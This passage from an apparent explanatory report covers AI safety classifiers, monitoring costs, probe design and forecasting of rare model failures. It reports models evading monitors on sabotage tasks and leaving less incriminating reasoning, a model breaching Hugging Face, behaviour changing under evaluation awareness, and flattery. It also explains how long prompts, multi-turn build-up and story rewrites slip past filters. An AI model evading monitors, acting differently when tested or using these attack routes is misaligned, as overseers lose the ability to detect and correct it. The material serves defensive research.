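| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
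| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe-led cascade | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and agrees with the arithmetic, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the probe-led cascade were no harder to break than the oldest design in the table, it would still have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The campaigns also differed in their rewards and some of their questions. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the nearly thirtyfold reduction in cost came with a serious loss of protection.

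The refusal rate rose slightly at the last step, from 0.036% to 0.050%. At a billion conversations a day, that increase would mean 140,000 more refusals daily. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science is a plausible cause, but the systems ran at different times, so something else may explain the rise.

Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, down 87% from the original system. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks, but attacks are probably so rare that this changes little. The choice of baseline matters more. The 87% is measured from the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. Measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues recorded for the older design on live traffic, the drop is about 32%.

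The two accounts also use different baselines for cost. The paper's 3.5% is a share of what the older safeguards cost, while Anthropic puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of serving traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, one of its larger models. The figures are compatible, since 3.5% of the older safeguards' 23.7% is about 0.8%. On a cheaper model, the same classifier would be a larger share of the serving cost.

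### Why OpenAI pays twenty times as much

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a monitoring system that also starts with activation classifiers at every token. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads. OpenAI does not charge customers for the monitoring and did not disclose how much of its total computing the system covers, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports.

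The system looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. The activation classifiers pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing than the last. These check the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of its actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers after the classifiers as a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response.

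OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Monitoring of this kind became mandatory for training by trial and error and for evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since August 7, it has also covered all other use of Astra with tools. The model that broke into Hugging Face had been running without such monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

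Both companies' first stages cost almost nothing, so by the cost formula, almost all of the difference between their total costs must come from how much they escalate and what they do with it. Anthropic's 1% cost and 5.5% escalation rate imply that checking an escalated exchange costs about a fifth as much as producing it. If OpenAI also escalated 5.5%, its 20% would imply that investigating a case costs about 3.6 times as much as the activity being investigated. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give an escalation rate, and a higher one would lower that multiple.

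A high cost per case would make sense for OpenAI's investigators. They have to decide whether an agent exceeded its authority, which can depend on what it was asked to do, what it did over hundreds of steps and why. Each message may look fine on its own. Anthropic's second stage, by contrast, is one small classifier that decides whether an exchange helps someone build a particular kind of weapon. The investigators can also take minutes over a case, whereas a filter that interrupts a customer's answer has to decide almost immediately.

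Suspicious activity is also probably more common in training runs and security evaluations than in ordinary chat, because they push models into situations where they may misbehave. Neither percentage includes everything the company spends on safeguards. Comparing the 20% with the 1% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's engineering is less efficient, or that agents can be supervised at Anthropic's 1% cost.

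Since September, customers' use of Astra has had similar protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misalignment in all external use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost". But in tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks, and it left less incriminating material in its written reasoning than its predecessor had.

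OpenAI's use of activation classifiers against misuse by customers is closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI added the classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and a sister model, Terra, for sensitive subjects. It reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. Someone whose request is blocked in ChatGPT or in Codex, its programming tool, can easily retry it on a less capable model. A wrongly blocked user then loses a few seconds and gets a somewhat worse answer, so the operator can set a lower threshold for blocking.

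### How long users have to wait

A check that uses little computing power can still be too slow. Cyril's (2026) comparison for the business software company Red Hat, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, measures latency (the delay a check adds) separately from safety performance and cost.

Small guard models make a decision in milliseconds, but the total delay depends on where the checks run and how many there are. If a 50-millisecond check screens the prompt before the main model starts, the user waits 50 milliseconds longer for the first word, which few people would notice. An agent that makes 1,000 calls in a row, with a check before and after each, would take 100 seconds longer, or ten minutes longer if each check took 300 milliseconds.

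The operator can hide some of this delay by starting the guard model and the main model together and holding back the answer until the check is done. If the main model needs 400 milliseconds to produce its first word, a 50-millisecond check adds no wait. The operator wastes the computing spent on blocked answers, but this is very little if it blocks one request in 2,000.

A cascade's average delay follows the same formula as its average cost. If the first stage takes 20 milliseconds and the second adds 500 milliseconds for 5.5% of traffic, the average delay is about 48 milliseconds. Most requests are delayed by only 20 milliseconds, however, while about one in 18 is delayed by 520. Like wrong blocks, the long delays probably fall repeatedly on the same people.

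Checks on the answer have to keep up with the model as it writes. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads new tokens in small batches and reuses its computation from earlier in the conversation. If the check falls behind, the operator has to either delay the text or risk showing some that the check would have blocked. During red-teaming of Anthropic's early prototype, an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Because of this error, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, although the classifier had worked correctly.

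Deployers have fewer ways to save money. DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses a system called SafeChat to moderate messages between couriers and customers. People write these messages, so no model has already processed them and a probe has no activations to reuse. DoorDash has to run a separate check on every message. It uses a cascade, in which a cheap filter handles most messages and language models check the doubtful ones. Its costs are therefore more like those of Anthropic's first cascade than those of its last, and the price of the filter that reads every message matters most. A courier standing at a locked door also needs the message to arrive quickly, so any language model that checks messages before delivery has to finish within a few seconds at most.

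## Why do safeguards that pass tests do worse on real traffic?

A classifier's measured error rates hold only for traffic like the data it was tested on. A filter that catches 95% of harmful messages in a test may catch far fewer once users paste in whole software projects, write in Swahili or talk to a chatbot for hours. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a safeguard was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. Whole models can have the same problem. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in tests but was overly flattering in use.

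Google DeepMind studied the problem in January 2026, and the work shaped the activation probes it now uses in Gemini. These probes check users' prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks.

### Making the test differ from the training

Researchers usually divide their examples into three sets. They train the classifier on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions and set the threshold, and keep the third for the final test. If all three sets come from one shuffled pool, they resemble each other, and the test measures only how the classifier handles examples like those it was trained on.

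DeepMind's researchers deliberately made their training, validation and test sets differ. They took harmless traffic for training from one Google product, and traffic for validation and testing from another. The ordinary short prompts in the test set were all coding questions, while those in the validation set included none.

The largest difference was length. The probes learned from 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000. To build the long prompts, the researchers surrounded a coding question or a harmful request with entire software projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. A programmer who uploads a company's code and asks for a bug fix sends a similar prompt.

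The test also included harmless questions that resemble attacks, known jailbreaks, and conversations that slowly turn malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro created a final group by rewriting attacks as stories. Rewriting can remove the harm along with the suspicious wording, so a rewritten attack counted only if it drew an answer at least as harmful as the one a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request.

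### How a long prompt hides a short attack

A probe scores every token and then combines the scores into one, most simply by averaging them. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is +0.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of a million tokens the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. DeepMind's averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

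An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that matter. It computes a relevance s and a value v for each token j, and combines them like this:

score = sum of exp(s_j) × v_j / sum of exp(s_j)

If the harmful tokens in the example have a relevance of 5 and the others 0, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. In the short prompt, the 100 harmful tokens have 94% of the weight, and the score is +9.4. In the long prompt, they have only 1.5% of the weight, and the score falls to −0.8. DeepMind's attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. It also flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so a team that checked only for false alarms would have found no errors.

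An attention probe usually makes this calculation several times in parallel, with a different set of learned weights (a "head") each time. A design called MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with its highest value anywhere in the prompt, then adds up the results. Adding harmless text cannot lower a maximum, so the attack in the example scores +10 at either length. But a million harmless tokens offer many chances for one unusually high value. A MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. When the researchers trained a probe with attention weighting and switched it to MultiMax only after training, it flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging during training had probably hidden isolated high values, so the probe never learned to avoid them.

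The researchers chose to continue with a design that combines the two ideas. It calculates the attention-weighted average within a small window that slides along the prompt, then takes the highest result. A harmful passage can dominate a window, while the averaging reduces the effect of single odd tokens, as Anthropic's smoothing does. This probe, which was trained without any long prompts, missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

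Training on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained that way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

### Error rates by type of traffic

The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to classify the same prompts. The table compares it with three of the probes.

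| Traffic | Error | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | Wrongly flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
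| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

No single classifier was best on every kind of traffic. The selected probe's error is 2.6% on the study's overall measure, even though the last row shows 42.5%. The measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is reasonable when attacks are rare. When missed attacks were given a fifth of their original weight, the same design wrongly flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 70% of the rewritten attacks.

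Even 0.2% is too high for blocking at large scale, but such a probe can serve as the first stage of a cascade. DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on everything, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending on more prompts made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where the language model was wrong. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for better accuracy.

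Determined attackers remain a problem, and they may need persistence more than skill. The researchers also let an attacking model learn from its failures over as many as ten turns, but found that repeating the first attempt worked better.

Multi-turn conversations also remain difficult. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many, but it wrongly flagged one in five harmless conversations about security. The training set had 41 multi-turn examples, which may have been too few.

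### What happens in long conversations

Long conversations can cause problems for the model's own safety training as well as for the filters around it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. For example, the model may recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI did not disclose how often this happened.

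OpenAI has since published several results, which are hard to compare. In October 2025 it reported more than 95% reliability on long conversations it had selected because models were likely to fail on them. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

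OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives scores for four successive models on a test in which a simulated user reacts to each answer instead of following a script. OpenAI measures the share of replies that stay within its policies. For self-harm, that share was 84.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 97.6% for GPT-5.2, 92.4% for GPT-5.3 and 91.3% for GPT-5.5. Newer models were not always safer on this test, although OpenAI considers GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 largely comparable.

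The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so real users should get far fewer bad replies than these scores suggest. When OpenAI tried GPT-5.5 Instant with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses and promised to investigate why the live results differed from the simulations. The simulated users may be unrealistically persistent, or the live checks may miss rare failures. OpenAI still included the simulated test in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. It also tests new models on recent conversations with identifying details removed, a practice it introduced for an earlier release.

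Salmani and Lewis (2026) tracked the decline turn by turn in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on one harmful medical request and one request about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. They ran 2,500 conversations of 51 replies for each model and request.

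The first reply was safe in 85–100% of cases. The rate fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and to 15–44% by the fifty-first. Most of the decline came early, with rates falling by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 16 to 23 over the next 45. A six-reply test would catch most of this decline, which a one-reply test would almost entirely miss.

The simulated user applied pressure throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of persistence. Llama Guard generally labeled the user's later messages as safer, while the model's replies kept getting worse, which suggests that earlier concessions matter. But Llama Guard may mislabel messages that look harmless alone and still pursue a harmful goal.

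Evidence on stronger models is mixed. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate computer screens, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus. Spreading an attack over four turns raised its success rate by about 20 percentage points on all three models, even with a guardrail in place. Claude agents with the guardrail failed in 44% of four-turn attacks, compared with 34% of single-request attacks for those without it. *ADVERSA* (2026), by contrast, found only four successful attacks in 15 conversations with frontier models, three of them in the first round. This shows that some attacks succeed without any build-up, though 15 conversations are too few to rule out a gradual decline.

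*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) extends the idea behind Anthropic's exchange classifier to the whole conversation. It adds a check that accumulates signs of risk from turn to turn, and sets the threshold by measuring false alarms on 1,000 ordinary multi-turn chats. The operator has to update a record of these signs for every session, and how to do this efficiently for long agent sessions is still an open problem.

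### Languages other than English

A guard model trained in English loses much of its accuracy in other languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two guard models built on the same base model, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The model trained in English averaged 64.2 across languages, while the one trained in many languages averaged 81.7. Switching to a newer version of a guard model may not help, since Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on both prompts and responses.

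The gap also varies by language. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) checked two guard models against human labels on 50 cases per language. Qwen Guard matched the human labels in all 50 Korean cases but only 35 Swahili ones, while Gemma Guard matched them in 44 Korean cases and 32 Swahili ones. The samples are small, and the human labelers read Korean translations of the answers, so translation errors may explain some of the disagreements. Researchers often use guard models to grade other models' answers, so a guard that is weak in Swahili can also lead them to misjudge how safe a chatbot is in that language.

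Mistakes in test labels also distort the comparisons. *HaloGuard 1.0* found that a benchmark for guard models labelled too much harmless content as harmful. A guard that correctly cleared this content got a worse score for missed harm.

The refusals that models learn in training follow a less predictable pattern. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 model configurations. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict, but 22 configurations failed most in English. Averaged over its configurations, xAI's Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The researchers found that Grok's failures to understand the other languages explained less than one percentage point of the difference.

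Grok accounts for 16 of the 22 configurations, many of which are the same model with different sampling settings, so the reversal may be specific to a few model families. The reversal is still a good reason for operators to test each language they serve rather than assume English is the safest. They should also ask each question several times, because answers in less common languages varied more between attempts.

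Collecting training data for every language would be expensive and may not be necessary. *CREST* (2025) presents a guard model that performed nearly as well in less common languages it wasn't trained on as in the languages it was trained on.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

Filters also make more mistakes on harmless questions about dangerous subjects. The probe DeepMind selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.

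Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, found a much larger problem with Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal law. A classifier not tuned for this subject wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions (36%), and another flagged 215 (90%). The second classifier processes the question and the safety rule separately before comparing them, which Chen believes makes it harder to detect that an alarming term is part of a legal enquiry.

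Tuning the first classifier on similar questions reduced the false alarms to 1 in 238 test questions, but it also lowered accuracy on a broader Chinese safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%. Chen then mixed general examples back into the training, which raised accuracy on the broader test to at least 64% and kept the gains on legal questions. The 238 questions came from the same collection as the training examples, so questions from a real law firm might well produce more false alarms.

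Results on easier tests can hide this weakness. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard model wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a widely used test of excessive caution. One XSTest prompt asks how not to "bomb" a school test. A filter can clear it by recognising that "bomb" means "fail". In Chen's legal questions the alarming words have their usual meaning, so the filter has to work out why the person is asking.

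### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model can suspect a test without acting differently, but in Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

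## What can a test before release say about very rare failures?

A test set can miss rare failures even if it perfectly resembles real traffic, because it is much smaller. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent test cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is about e^(−pn), which falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3. So after n tests without a failure, an operator can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

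| Clean test cases | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. The bound holds only if the test cases resemble real traffic, so distribution shift can push the real rate well above it. The cases must also be independent, which 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions are not, and whoever grades the answers must recognise every failure.

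Test sets of billions of cases are too expensive to run, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each case.

### The same question asked 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a question 9,999 times and answer it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test misses when it collects only one answer per question. They asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. For each question, they collected one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next token, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

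Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models.

With this many attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge could inflate the result. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the questions even if the model had refused every time. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, because even if every flag on Olmo's answers were a mistake, it would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. If it was as reliable on Llama's answers, most of the 74% is real.

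### Forecasting the riskiest query

A model may answer a query harmlessly in a test and still have some chance of answering it harmfully another time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, and uses it to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. The method has four steps.

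1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for roughly the riskiest query in 1,000, the next for the riskiest in 500, and so on.
4. Fit the straight line log(1/n) = a × ψ + b to those ten points and extend it to a larger n. The score it gives converts back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

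Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries yields the first two rows of this table. For simplicity, the line here goes through two points instead of ten.

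| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | −2.63 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | −2.22 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | −1.81 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.41 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | −1.00 | forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 with every tenfold increase in queries. A test that took one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful answers, but the riskiest query in a million is forecast to get one about one time in 15.

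The extended line also gives the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful, which is 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even when each query carries very little risk. A billion queries that each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and did this for two Claude models and their base versions.

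The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and a low forecast creates false confidence.

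For most of these tests, the researchers computed the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out the many other ways a model could word the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

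The method also worked on queries that were not attacks. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was much smaller when no tested prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

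All of these deployments were much smaller than a commercial one. Predicting from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests extends the line by six orders of magnitude, and the experiments covered at most about three. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they did not test this or study attackers who adapt to the model.

### Using a less safe copy of the model

The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, but estimating them by sampling thousands of answers to every query is slow. Two methods from 2026 speed up the estimation by using a version of the model that fails more often.

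Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the technique that Pinterest applies when it chooses which posts to label. They make the unsafe version by activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it writes. They then draw k answers from the unsafe version and correct for the difference between the two models:

estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

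Here h(x) is 1 if the judge finds answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability of the original model writing x, and Q(x) is the probability of the unsafe version writing it. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives the same answer 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the original would probably produce no harmful answers. The unsafe version would produce about 100, each with a weight of P(x)/Q(x) = 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct risk of 1 in 10,000.

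In practice, the unsafe version has to stay close to the original model. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but the original might almost never write them, which leaves the estimate dependent on a few samples with very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models and search automatically for the combination that gives the steadiest estimates. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts.

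The saving let the researchers study how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the riskiest rewording. A test with one wording per topic can easily miss such a difference.

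They also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But this was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same question in both.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead extrapolate from models that fail more often. (A rollout is one complete sampled answer.) They blend the small model Qwen 3 4B with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 for the unsafe copy to 1 for the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, and find that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They then extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's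 rate.

If the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line reaches one in a million at α = 1. But 100 rollouts at α = 0.6 could easily show two compliant answers instead of one, which would change the estimate to about 1 in 30,000. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this error by using smaller steps and often more points.

The thirtyfold saving was measured on a somewhat different task. The researchers took prompts that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tested how well each method could separate those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate precisely. The experiment covered one small model and 200 prompts, and the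 straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

Both methods need access to the model's internals or exact output probabilities, so they suit developers better than deployers. Angell and colleagues left reasoning models and multi-turn conversations for later work.

### When the test set lacks the dangerous kind of query

Sampling more answers to each query cannot make up for a query missing from the test set. Suppose that ordinary requests have a 1 in 10 million chance of a harmful answer, but that one request in a million is of an unusual kind, perhaps a mixture of two languages and computer code, and gets a harmful answer half the time.

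A test of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing none of the unusual kind. Even if the operator measures every elicitation probability in the test perfectly, it then has data only on ordinary requests and would forecast about 100 failures a day at a billion daily requests. In use, the ordinary requests do cause about 100 failures a day, but the 1,000 unusual ones cause another 500, so the real total is six times the forecast. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 3 million test requests for a 95% chance of including at least one unusual request.

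*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analysed when the forecast from Jones and colleagues is too high or too low.

| Cause of the error | Usual effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Chance in which queries have the ten highest scores | Too high |
| Scores rise more slowly with rarity than a straight line | Too high |
| Scores rise faster with rarity than a straight line | Too low |
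| The test set lacks a rare, risky kind of query | Too low, sometimes badly |

The effect in the first row comes from how the method assigns ranks. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the 1-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score in a sample is, on average, rarer than that. The fitted scores and the forecast therefore rise too quickly. A different formula for the ranks can remove this bias, but not the random variation around it. The bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues found that forecasts were too high more often than too low.

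On real prompts, the errors went the other way. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set only eight times as big.

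If a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no formula can reliably forecast rare failures from a small test. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's failures from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They allow only adjustments that would lower a task's risk, because a model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

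In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training the model only to be safer reduced it less than sixfold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model less typically reduced the error 3.3-fold. The training set still has to contain the rare kinds of task, or something similar enough for the model to learn from. A developer can look for such tasks in its records of real use.

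### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described evaluations built from production traffic. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published a fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts known kinds. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

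OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included disallowed content, such as hate, and misleading conduct, such as lying about tool use. The median error of its forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean a true rate of about 7 or 15.

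The replay method was also better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. The usual tests consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, the replay method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13, and the difficult prompts 7. With smaller changes included, the replay method was right about 20 of 27, and the difficult prompts 16.

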